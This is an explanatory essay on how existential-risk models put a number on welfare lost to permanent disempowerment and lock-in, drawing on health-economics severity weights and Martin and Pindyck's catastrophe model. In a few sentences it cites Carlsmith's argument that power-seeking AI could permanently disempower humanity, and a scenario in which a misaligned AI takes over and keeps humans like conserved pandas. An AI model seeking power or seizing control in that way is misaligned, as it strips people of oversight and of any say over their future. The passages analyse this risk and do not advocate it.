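# How existential risk models count the welfare lost to permanent disempowerment and lock-in

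## Two ways to count a loss that people survive

Existential risks are threats that could drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. Some, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, could kill everyone. In others, people live on under a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, in the remains of a civilisation that never rebuilds, or in a world they no longer control. Anyone dividing money or effort between these risks needs a way to compare them. One common way is to add up welfare in person-years, where a person-year is one person living for one year.

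Extinction is easy to count in this unit because it removes every future person-year, along with all the welfare those years would have held. A permanent dictatorship may remove no person-years but still make people's lives worse. Modellers have two conventions for putting a number on that loss. They can give every person-year a severity weight, which is the fraction of its normal welfare that has been lost, or they can treat some share of the population as having lost all their welfare and everyone else as unharmed. The two totals match exactly under the right assumptions, so modellers may be tempted to swap conventions without checking that those assumptions hold.

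### Catastrophes with survivors

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to an older definition by Nick Bostrom, and also discusses alternatives that define it directly by lost value. Extinction meets Ord's definition because it leaves humanity with no potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds two outcomes that people survive. One is unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation. The other is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

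Lock-in, the broader idea, is a state of values, institutions or power that nobody can reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists decisions that might become permanent, including the creation of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources outside the solar system. Lock-in need not be bad, and the paper recommends trying to improve what gets locked in.

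Permanent disempowerment is a narrower concept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of any realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that it could happen without an acute disaster, as people gradually hand over decisions they later cannot reclaim. Under their definition, humanity could still survive and prosper materially.

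That allowance complicates a welfare count, because the definition specifies who is in control but not how well people live. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, keeps the two questions separate. The fifth premise of his argument is that power-seeking by AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the fifth and still doubt the sixth, and Carlsmith says he does not assume it is always good for humans to keep power. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the questions further with a case in which a misaligned AI takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens*, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Pandas in a well-run reserve may not be badly off, and the same could be true of these humans. Whoever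 builds the model therefore has to choose a severity weight, because the word "disempowerment" does not imply one.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The idea of sorting catastrophes by scope and intensity goes back at least to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is the harm to each individual in it. Bostrom used only two levels of intensity, endurable and terminal. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, a genocide as local and terminal, and an existential risk as global and terminal.

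The better-known version of the grid, in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has five levels of scope (personal, local, global, trans-generational and pan-generational) and three of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing). Its global row contains a warming of a hundredth of a degree (imperceptible), the thinning of the ozone layer (endurable) and "ephemeral global tyranny" (crushing). The tyranny does not count as an existential risk because it ends. Existential risks are crushing in severity and affect all, or almost all, future generations.

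Scope therefore includes time. "How many people" means how many over how many generations, which is close to a count of person-years. The severity axis is cruder. A crushing harm is one that causes death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life", so killing everyone and permanently wrecking everyone's life fall in the same cell. Bostrom regards the failures that humanity survives as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, with potentially similar losses of expected value. That may be enough for qualitative sorting, but a modeller needs to know whether life under the permanent tyranny has lost 30 percent of its worth or 95 percent, and the grid doesn't show this. Bostrom also mentions that the axis could continue past "crushing" to "hellish", for conditions much worse than death, but doesn't explore that region.

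The assumptions he states alongside the grid are close to a formula. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that the value of a life of given quality and length doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists.

### The loss formula

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v(t)*, is the value of humanity at that moment. Its length, written *τ*, is the duration of humanity's future, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. The value of an event that changes the course of history is the area between the old curve and the new one. Extinction cuts the curve short, whereas a bad lock-in lowers it and can leave its length unchanged. If the curve rises permanently by a constant amount *δv*, the change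 is worth *δv* × *τ*. Ord introduces this result for permanent improvements, but a permanent drop of *δv* loses the same amount.

Since the total is average height times length, a loss can come from a lower average height or a shorter length. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* objects that the phrase "existential risk" does not distinguish between these two quite different losses.

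To get from the curve to person-years, split its height into the number of people alive and the welfare of each. The loss from a catastrophe is then a sum over years:

L = Σ N(t) × [b(t) − w(t)]

N(t) is the number of people who would be alive in year *t* without the catastrophe. The baseline, b(t), is the average welfare they would have had, and w(t) is the average with the catastrophe. A person-year that nobody gets to live counts as zero welfare. This zero level is the welfare at which a year of life is neither better nor worse for the person than not living it. Counting the missing people at zero lets one formula cover both extinction and lock-in. After extinction, w(t) is 0 in every later year, so the whole baseline is lost. Under lock-in, w(t) falls to some lower level, and part of the baseline remains if life is still better than not living.

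The formula makes stronger assumptions than Ord's curve, which requires only that value is roughly quantitative and that each piece of it belongs to a particular time. Ord's framework could, for example, include a penalty for inequality within a given year. The sum over person-years has no place for one because it adds each person's welfare without comparing it to anyone else's.

### Deriving the two conventions

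Suppose first that everyone loses the same fraction *s* of baseline welfare, called the severity weight. Each person then has welfare (1 − s) × b(t), so the gap in the formula is s × b(t) and the total loss is *s* times total baseline welfare. A weight of 0 means no loss, 1 means a year of life is as bad as not living, and anything above 1 means it is worse. Health economists similarly weight years of life by their quality to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

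Suppose instead that a fraction *f* of the people, called the population share, lose all their welfare while the rest keep their full baseline welfare. The average gap is then f × b(t), and the loss is *f* times the total baseline welfare, the same expression as before with a different letter.

If the population stays at 8 billion for 100 years, the total is 800 billion person-years. If each person-year has a baseline welfare of 1, the baseline total is also 800 billion. With s = 0.3, everyone lives but each year is worth 0.7, so the loss is 0.3 × 800 billion = 240 billion. With f = 0.3, the population is 2.4 billion smaller throughout the century, so the loss is 2.4 billion × 100, which is also 240 billion.

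| Outcome over 100 years | Person-years lived | Welfare of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Extinction at the start | 0 | none | 800 billion |
| Severity weight, s = 0.3 | 800 billion | 0.7 | 240 billion |
| Population share, f = 0.3 | 560 billion | 1 | 240 billion |

The last two rows have the same loss, even though one describes a century in which 8 billion people live diminished lives and the other a century in which 5.6 billion live normal ones. The formula uses only the average fraction of welfare lost, so it would also give 240 billion if half the population lost 60 percent and the other half lost nothing.

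Real scenarios do not always fit one convention. Greaves describes survivable catastrophes as generally cases in which the size of the future population, its welfare, or both fall so far that total welfare falls massively. She gives three examples. Extreme climate change could permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can support, which is literally a loss of a share of the population. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control and leave most future people with very low welfare, which calls for a severity weight. A nuclear war or pandemic could permanently leave a small population at subsistence level, which requires both numbers. If a share *f* of the population is gone and the survivors each lose a fraction *s* of their welfare, the fraction of baseline welfare lost is f + (1 − f) × s. With both set at 0.3, this is 0.51, or 408 billion person-years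 in the example. Adding the two losses would give 480 billion and count some of the damage twice.

A population share can also be used purely as an accounting device. A modeller may believe that nobody dies in a takeover and still enter it as "30 percent of humanity lost", because the model has an input for deaths but none for quality of life. The total is correct if people lose 30 percent of their welfare on average. But the entry doesn't describe what happens to them, and a later reader may well mistake it for a death toll.

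### Horizon, probability and who counts

A horizon of 100 years is arbitrary, and the absolute loss depends heavily on it. Bostrom's conservative case is one billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ person-years. That is more than a million times the 800 billion above, and at a severity of 0.3 the loss is 3 × 10¹⁷. But over either horizon, the loss is 30 percent of the loss from extinction, as long as the severity stays constant and the lock-in lasts as long as humanity otherwise would have. The severity weight therefore matters much more than the length of the future when comparing extinction with a truly permanent lock-in.

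Permanence is a matter of probability. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. She would still call its arrival an existential catastrophe. The chance of overthrow reduces the expected loss by at most 1 percent, from 240 billion to 237.6 billion. The reduction would be that large only if any overthrow came immediately and undid all the damage.

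Models also have to compare a guaranteed loss of quality with a small chance of losing everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times. In the terms used here, the choice is between a severity weight of 0.05 for everyone and a 0.01 probability of extinction.

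The paper splits the effect of any action into the part that comes from changing the chance of existential catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Let *V* be the value of the future without the world government, provided humanity survives. The government raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1, which adds 0.01 × *V*. It also lowers the value of a future in which humanity survives from *V* to 0.95 × *V*, which subtracts 0.05 × *V*. The net loss is 4 percent of *V*. Bostrom's proposed "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It still favours the government, because a 5 percent loss is too mild to count as an existential catastrophe.

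The two options are equally good if the severity weight is 1 percent, and the world government is better if the weight is lower. Nobody can measure the long-run cost of a somewhat more authoritarian world to within a few percentage points, so this example is more useful for showing that small permanent losses matter than for judging world government.

N(t) also depends on whose person-years it includes. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so people not yet born count in full and extinction is normally an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count. If, for example, the 8 billion people now alive had 40 years left on average, 320 billion person-years would be at stake, and a severity of 0.3 throughout would mean a loss equivalent to 96 billion. Ord says his framework can accommodate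 the total view and some person-affecting views. It cannot accommodate a view that ranks outcomes by the average welfare of all people who will ever live, because that average is not a sum of separate contributions from each period.

These views also affect whether extinction is a good benchmark for measuring other losses. Greaves observes that people who doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to regard some survivable outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover, as catastrophes. For them, describing such an outcome as "30 percent as bad as extinction" may not convey much.

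The count can also include beings other than humans. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's remark that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general. A future with many contented machine minds and a few neglected humans could count as a near-total loss or almost no loss, depending on whose welfare is included.

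### When the two conventions agree

The match at 240 billion holds under six conditions:

1. Welfare adds up linearly across people, so that ten people losing a tenth each is exactly as bad as one person losing everything.
2. No severity exceeds 1. A population share cannot go above the whole population, so it has no way to express lives worse than not living.
3. Both losses last equally long.
4. A risk to everyone has the same value as a certain loss to some: a 30 percent chance that all die counts the same as the certain death of 30 percent.
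5. Both conventions measure the loss from the same baseline.
6. Both count the same beings.

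## Severity weights in health economics

Health economists have attached severity weights to person-years for decades. A health service may have to choose between a drug that adds years to a few lives and one that relieves pain for many people, so it needs a unit that measures both benefits. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures healthy time lived, and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures healthy time lost.

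Health economists compute quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying each year of life by a quality weight *q*, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at *q* = 0.6 make 6 QALYs, which is 4 fewer than ten years in full health. The severity weight *s* is 1 − *q*, or 0.4 here.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health. They are the unit of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to compare the harm done by diseases, injuries and risk factors. A DALY total is the sum of the years of life lost to early death and the "years lived with disability" (YLDs). Researchers calculate the YLDs for a condition by multiplying the number of people living with it by a disability weight (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*). The weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss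 equivalent to death), so it measures only the severity of health loss.

The weights below come from *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), which estimated 235 weights. Later rounds still use the same surveys, for example in the 2021 round's study of autism, *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*.

| Health state | Disability weight (95% interval) | Years in the state that equal one year lost to death |
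|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 (0.001–0.008) | 250 |
| Blindness | 0.187 (0.124–0.260) | 5.3 |
| Moderate depressive episode | 0.396 (0.267–0.531) | 2.5 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 (0.606–0.900) | 1.3 |

Suppose a million people spend a year with moderate depression. The burden is 1,000,000 × 0.396 = 396,000 YLDs, with a range of 267,000 to 531,000 based on the interval around the weight. If 1,000 other people died of the condition, each 30 years early, they would add 30,000 years of life lost and bring the total to 426,000 DALYs. The 396,000 figure would be the same if 0.396 were a share of the population instead of a severity weight.

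### How researchers obtain the weights

Most QALY weights in Britain come from the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) produced the newest British weights in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of these states and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest.

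They used time trade-off, in which an interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter life of *x* years in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until the respondent considers the two equally good. If q is the state's quality weight and full health has a weight of 1, then 10 × q = x × 1, so q = x/10. A respondent who considers seven healthy years as good as ten in the impaired state gives that state a quality weight of 0.7 and a severity of 0.3.

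The standard gamble replaces the shorter life with a risk of death. The respondent can stay in the impaired state for certain or take a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills at once. When the respondent is indifferent, q = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals *p*. A person who would accept at most a 30 percent risk of death has again given the state a severity of 0.3. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) used this method and several others in a household survey for *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*.

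The two methods can give different answers. Time trade-off asks people to give up the last years of a life, and those who care less about the distant future will give up more of them, which makes the state look worse. In a standard gamble, people who dislike risk will accept only a small chance of death, which makes the same state look milder. If someone would give up three years in ten but accept only a 15 percent risk of death, time trade-off gives a severity of 0.3 and the standard gamble gives 0.15 for the same illness. Salomon and colleagues list time preference, risk aversion and aversion to inequality among the attitudes that can distort such answers.

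In the Global Burden of Disease surveys, respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and pick the healthier one. Researchers use the share who pick each person to estimate how far apart the two health states are in severity. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the estimated distance. In the statistical model, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(v_A − v_B), where *v* is each state's position on a scale of health and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An even split implies a distance of 0, meaning the two states are about equally bad, and an 84 percent majority implies a distance of about 1.

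These distances don't measure how bad each state is compared with death, so the 2010 surveys added a second kind of question for 30 of the states. Respondents chose which of two health programmes does more good, one that saves lives or one that prevents a non-fatal condition in more people. If respondents judge that preventing a lifelong condition in 3,000 people is as good as saving 1,000 lives, the condition's weight is 1,000/3,000, or about 0.33.

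To answer this question, people must convert directly between a severity weight and a population share, which they seem to find hard. When researchers repeated it in four European countries in 2013, a separate analysis suggested that the answers were not valid. Salomon and colleagues therefore kept the anchor from the 2010 surveys and used only the paired comparisons from the new ones. The paired comparisons are more reliable, though imperfect. When 7,810 respondents saw the same pair twice, 71 percent gave the same answer both times.

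### States worse than being dead

*Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, points out that any state people consider worse than dead must have a negative value, because the QALY scale fixes "dead" at 0. Ordinary time trade-off can't produce a negative value, because a respondent has no more years in full health to give up once *x* reaches zero.

The British study got around this by adding healthy years to trade with, a device called lead time. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Respondents now compare ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with *x* years in full health followed by death. For a respondent who is indifferent between them, x = 10 + 10 × q. If x is five, the respondent treats the ten bad years as cancelling five good ones,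 so q = −0.5 and the severity is 1.5. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives q = −1. Some respondents might go lower if they had more healthy years to trade, so the planned statistical models treat an answer of −1 as "−1 or worse".

The lowest value in the finished UK set is −0.567, for extreme problems on all five dimensions. The corresponding severity is 1.567, so a year in that state offsets more than half a year of full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has required the UK set in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. The British set from the 1990s had a similar lowest value of −0.594. A German set, used in the lymphoma study *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life*, has a lowest value of −0.661.

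The lowest value in England's own set, from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), is −0.285. In that set, 5.1 percent of health states have values below zero, compared with more than a third in the 1990s set. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both the 2018 set and the new UK set to the same questionnaires from 7,169 adults. The averages were almost identical, at 0.885 and 0.891. Among people who rated their health as very bad, the average was 0.313 under the English set and 0.243 under the UK set, mainly because the two sets value severe pain differently.

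Researchers disagree about why the floors differ so much. Critics of the English study complained that its respondents made little use of the worse-than-dead task and often gave easy answers such as 0 or 0.5. The research team rejected some of this criticism. Surveys agree closely on ordinary ill health but much less on the worst states, which a modeller of a cruel dictatorship would need. The questionnaires provide little evidence about these states, since only 1.2 percent of the English respondents scored below zero even on the new UK scale, and the survey excluded people living in institutions.

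Under disability weights, no condition can count as worse than death, because Salomon and colleagues pass their estimates through a function whose output always lies between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). The loss per person-year in DALYs therefore cannot exceed 1, which is also the maximum for a population share.

### Imagination, duration and adding up

All these methods assume that respondents can imagine a state from a brief description, which was 35 words or fewer in the Global Burden of Disease household surveys. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss left out the difficulty of communicating and relating to other people, and the condition received a weight of 0.033. After Salomon and colleagues added that difficulty to the description, the weight rose to 0.215. When they added incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck, its weight rose from 0.047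 to 0.296. Respondents had apparently not imagined important consequences, including social ones, that the descriptions left out.

The methods also assume that a year in a health state is equally bad however long the state lasts. Researchers need this assumption to apply a value from a ten-year trade-off to a month or a lifetime. Salomon and colleagues tested part of it by telling some respondents that both health states would last a week and others that both would last for life. Across 108 states, the two groups' results had a correlation of 0.981.

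That correlation is reassuring about the relative positions of the states, but less so about the absolute size of their weights, because a correlation stays high if every weight doubles. In a Japanese survey of 37,318 people, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, the weights also correlated highly with the global ones, yet 24.3 percent of the comparable states differed by more than a factor of two. The test of duration also did not examine whether a lifelong condition is worse, per year and relative to death, than a short one.

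Finally, analysts add up the weighted years of different people. A time trade-off interview measures how one person would trade quality for length within a single life, so to total the results, an analyst has to assume that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone. Cheng and colleagues note that recent critics doubt whether such surveys can support comparisons between people. A severity weight and a population share agree only if the years are added linearly, and NICE departs from this by giving extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions.

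### Patients, the public and adaptation

Most of these weights come from the public, and most members of the public have never lived in the health states they rate. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, people with low back pain valued their health states 0.098 higher on average than the public did (95 percent interval 0.082 to 0.115). This gap exceeds the 0.05 to 0.08 that researchers regard as the smallest difference that matters to patients on the questionnaire used.

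In the previous section's example of a century at a severity of 0.3, a gap of this size would reduce the loss from 240 billion to about 162 billion person-years. The calculation shows how much the estimated loss can depend on whom the researchers ask, although nothing suggests that a figure from back pain applies to lock-in.

One explanation is that people adapt to an illness by rearranging their lives around it and finding new sources of satisfaction, so they suffer less than outsiders expect. The back-pain study doesn't support this, because the gap did not grow systematically the longer patients had been in pain. But its evidence is limited. It relied mostly on ratings on a visual scale, which don't require respondents to give anything up, and it compared patients at different stages, which is a weaker test than following the same people for years.

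Healthy people may also misjudge illness. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes a "focusing illusion", in which they concentrate on what a disease impairs and overlook what it leaves intact. It also reports two meta-analyses that disagree about whether patients and the public differ. This disagreement may come partly from the question asked. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, the two groups give almost identical values to hypothetical states, but patients give higher values when they rate their own state and the public rates an imagined one. With time trade-off, however, patients gave lower values than the public. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think measurement methods probably account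 for most of the gap.

Better data would not settle whose ratings to use. *Whom should we ask?* found 82 articles with arguments on one side or the other. Salomon and colleagues treat adaptation as a source of error, because a patient who has adjusted to blindness still can't see and may understate the loss of health. Someone measuring welfare may count the same adjustment as a real improvement in the patient's life. The choice would matter just as much for disempowerment. If people born into a lock-in felt content because they had never known anything else, a modeller who counts felt welfare would assign a low severity, while one who counts lost freedom as a harm in itself would assign a higher one.

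### From lost health to lost control

The published weights transfer badly to permanent disempowerment. A fit, calm person living under a permanent dictatorship would report no problems on any of the five EQ-5D dimensions, and so would score 1, which is a severity of 0. Fear of the police might be recorded under anxiety, but no dimension covers the loss of any say over the future.

Disability weights also leave out lost welfare. The Global Burden of Disease researchers chose to measure only lost health, partly because they expected it to vary less between societies. Salomon and colleagues observe that the same disability can reduce welfare less in a country with disability insurance than in one without it. The welfare cost of disempowerment probably depends even more on people's surroundings, so a single weight for it would average over very different lives. Given how much one added phrase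 changed the weight for hearing loss, a modeller would do better to describe several specific outcomes and weight each one.

Comparing these losses to illness can still help people grasp their size. The 5 percent loss under the world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* is close to the disability weight for moderate low back pain (0.054). Although back pain is familiar and the pooled surveys had more than 60,000 respondents, the uncertainty interval for that weight runs from 0.035 to 0.079.

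Researchers also cannot check ratings of a permanent global lock-in against experience, because nobody has lived in one. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates the question of whose values to use from whether people rate their own state or an imagined one. Researchers can compare the two kinds of rating for back pain, but every rating of a lock-in would be of an imagined state. Later sections discuss what people under existing dictatorships report about lost political freedom, but those regimes are local and may fall.

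Permanence is a separate problem for time trade-off, which works because respondents can give up some years of life to improve the others. A lock-in lasting thousands of years would far outlast any respondent, and most of its victims would be other people. An interviewer could still ask about ten years under a dictatorship, and the loss formula in the previous section could then multiply the yearly severity by the number of years. But this works only if the yearly severity is the same whether or not the lock-in will end. Knowing that no change is possible might make every year worse, and answers about ten years wouldn't reflect that. The programme-comparison question could cover whole populations, by asking what share of humanity would have to die for the loss to equal a century of lock-in, but questions of this kind produced unusable answers in Europe.

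Modellers can't avoid choosing a severity weight. A model that counts only deaths gives a bloodless takeover a weight of 0, and a model that treats every existential catastrophe as extinction gives it a weight of 1. Both numbers are harder to defend than a range. Suppose a modeller considers severities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely. The loss in the century-long example is then 80, 400 or 720 billion person-years, with an average of 400 billion. Readers can see which conclusions hold across the range and can substitute their own numbers, as they can with the quality weights in Bostrom's timing model, which a later section covers.

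An explicit weight can still mislead, especially if the modeller caps it at 1 out of habit. If the same modeller adds a 10 percent chance that life under the lock-in is as bad as the worst state in the UK value set (a severity of 1.567), the average severity rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, and the expected loss rises to about 485 billion.

Changing the weights also changes priorities. The new British set gives most impaired states higher values than the old one, so extra years in those states count for more and relieving them tends to count for less. In its consultation on the change, NICE reported that life-extending medicines for conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective, and acknowledged that treatments for some chronic and disabling conditions could become less so. A lower severity weight for lock-in would similarly favour preventing extinction over preventing dictatorship.

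## Martin and Pindyck: lower consumption for everyone or death for some

Health surveys compare illness with death by asking people to trade away years of life, whereas economists who study catastrophes usually measure losses in money. Most of their models have counted only lost income and left out deaths. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020; final version in the *Economic Journal*, 2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths to a model of this kind, which lets them compare a loss spread over everyone with the deaths of a few people.

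Martin and Pindyck model a population of identical people whose consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, grows steadily. Two kinds of catastrophe can strike at random, each more than once. A consumption catastrophe permanently lowers everyone's consumption by some fraction and kills nobody. A death catastrophe kills a random fraction of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. The death catastrophe is modeled on the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about 4 to 5 percent of the people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption.

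In this model, the population never regains the share that was killed, an assumption the next section discusses. It keeps growing from its lower level, so the gap between it and the population without the catastrophe grows too. At Martin and Pindyck's 1 percent growth rate, the number of missing people after a century is 2.7 times the number killed, and nearly all of them are descendants who never came to exist. The model counts each of them as a death. Martin and Pindyck say they have nothing new to offer on the philosophy of valuing human life, but this accounting is close to the total view.

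### Utility with constant relative risk aversion

People in the model get utility only from consumption, *C*, through the formula

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

This is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility. The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. *Why wait?* (2026) defines relative risk aversion as the percentage by which marginal utility, the value of one more unit, falls when resources rise by 1 percent. With η = 2, a person who becomes 1 percent richer values the next unit about 2 percent less. "Constant" means that this percentage is the same for rich and poor. Growiec and Prettner, whose model a later section covers, also use CRRA utility.

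At η = 2 the formula reduces to −1/C. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 then raises utility by 0.5, while halving it lowers utility by 1. Someone with this utility function would value a coin toss between half and one and a half times normal consumption equally with a guaranteed 0.75 of normal. At η = 4, the guaranteed amount falls to 0.62. According to Martin and Pindyck, research in finance and macroeconomics puts η between 2 and 5.

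The negative values cause no problem while everyone is alive, because only differences in utility matter. Treating a dead person as someone who consumes nothing, however, makes a single death infinitely bad, because utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero when η is above 1. Giving the dead a utility of 0 instead makes death better than being alive with a utility of −1. Climate economists have met the same difficulty, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a model that keeps the loss finite by putting a floor, labelled D for "death", under consumption.

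### The value of a statistical life

Martin and Pindyck place death on the utility scale by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each require an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million between them for one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. When the risk is small,

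VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w)

where *w* is wealth, u(w) is utility if alive, v(w) is utility if dead and u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The top line is the utility lost by dying, and the bottom line converts it into money.

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life fall between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. Americans consumed about $41,000 each in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over a lifetime, so the average multiple gives a value of $11.2 million. US regulators use $9 million to $10 million. Martin and Pindyck call the multiple *s*, but it is called *k* here to avoid confusion with the severity weight.

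If normal consumption is 1, one more unit adds utility at a rate of 1, and so a death costs *k* units of utility. They then work out how little a living person would have to consume to lose the same amount. As a fraction of normal consumption, the answer is

ε = [1 + k(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

With k = 7 and η = 2, ε is 1/8, so dying is as bad as living on an eighth of normal consumption. The formula gives 0.26 for η = 3 and 0.36 for η = 4. (Both working papers print 0.27 and 0.42, which don't match it.)

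Martin and Pindyck remark that most people would far prefer living on a quarter of normal consumption to dying. Their model gives the same ranking at η = 2, where the drop in consumption reduces utility by 3 units and death reduces it by 7. But their main results use η = 3, where the drop reduces utility by 7.5 units, slightly more than death does.

### Converting deaths into lost consumption

If a fraction *f* of the population dies, the loss averages f × k units of utility per person. If everyone's consumption falls by a fraction *x* instead, each person loses [(1 − x)^(1−η) − 1] / (η − 1). The two losses are equal when

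x = 1 − [1 + f × k × (η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

Suppose 5 percent of people die, about the same share as in 1918–19. With *k* = 7 and *η* = 2, the loss is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. In this model, a permanent fall of *x* in everyone's consumption is equally bad when 1/(1 − *x*) = 1.35, which makes *x* about 26 percent.

| Share killed | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption: k = 3, η = 2 | k = 7, η = 2 | k = 7, η = 4 |
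|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Martin and Pindyck give the figures for 5 and 10 percent at *k* = 7, and the rest follow from the same formula. A higher VSL makes deaths worse, so the equivalent fall in consumption is larger. More curvature makes the equivalent fall smaller, because any given fall in consumption becomes more painful while the VSL keeps the loss from a death fixed at *k*.

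### Why equal percentages are not equal losses

Killing a tenth of the population removes a tenth of all the welfare above the zero level, because each victim loses everything. Cutting everyone's consumption by a tenth removes only 1.6 percent of it at η = 2, because each person loses 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11 of the 7 units of utility they would lose by dying. The deaths are therefore more than six times as bad. The ratio approaches *k* as the share killed and the equal percentage cut in consumption get smaller.

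The earlier version of the paper, Pindyck and Martin's *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (2017), directly compares a repeated catastrophe that cuts consumption with one that kills, where both have the same frequency and the same average size, about 10 percent. At every curvature they tried, society would pay more to avert the deadly one.

Dividing the utility cost of a fall in consumption by *k* turns it into a severity weight:

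s = [(1 − x)^(1−η) − 1] / [k × (η − 1)]

These are the weights for k = 7:

| Permanent fall in consumption | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 25% | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 1.07 | 3.00 |

Losing a quarter of one's consumption has about the same weight as moderate low back pain in the health surveys. The choice of η hardly matters for losses of this size, but it matters a great deal for the deep losses in a model of existential catastrophe. Losing three quarters of one's consumption is less than half as bad as dying if η = 2, but three times as bad as dying if η = 4.

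The VSL has a simpler effect, because the weight is inversely proportional to *k*. If *k* is 3 instead of 7, every number in the table is 2.3 times as large, and halving everyone's consumption has a severity of 0.33 even at η = 2.

The two conventions still match when the loss is measured in welfare, but they appear not to if someone reads a percentage of consumption as a percentage of welfare.

### What society would pay to avert pandemics

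Martin and Pindyck convert these losses into willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and for ever, to remove a threat. In their low-risk scenario, a pandemic arrives every 50 years and kills 4 percent of the population, on average. Recessions and other economic disasters occur about every 13 years, with an average loss of 12 percent. With η = 3 and k = 7, society would give up around 10 percent of consumption to end pandemics and 23 percent to end the economic disasters. In a high-risk scenario, where pandemics arrive twice as often and economic losses are smaller but more frequent, the figures are 18 and 31 percent.

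Each threat raises the value of removing the other. An economy at risk of disasters will be poorer on average, and a unit of consumption matters more to poorer people, whether they give it up or lose it. Martin and Pindyck find that willingness to pay to end pandemics would be about a third lower without the economic risk.

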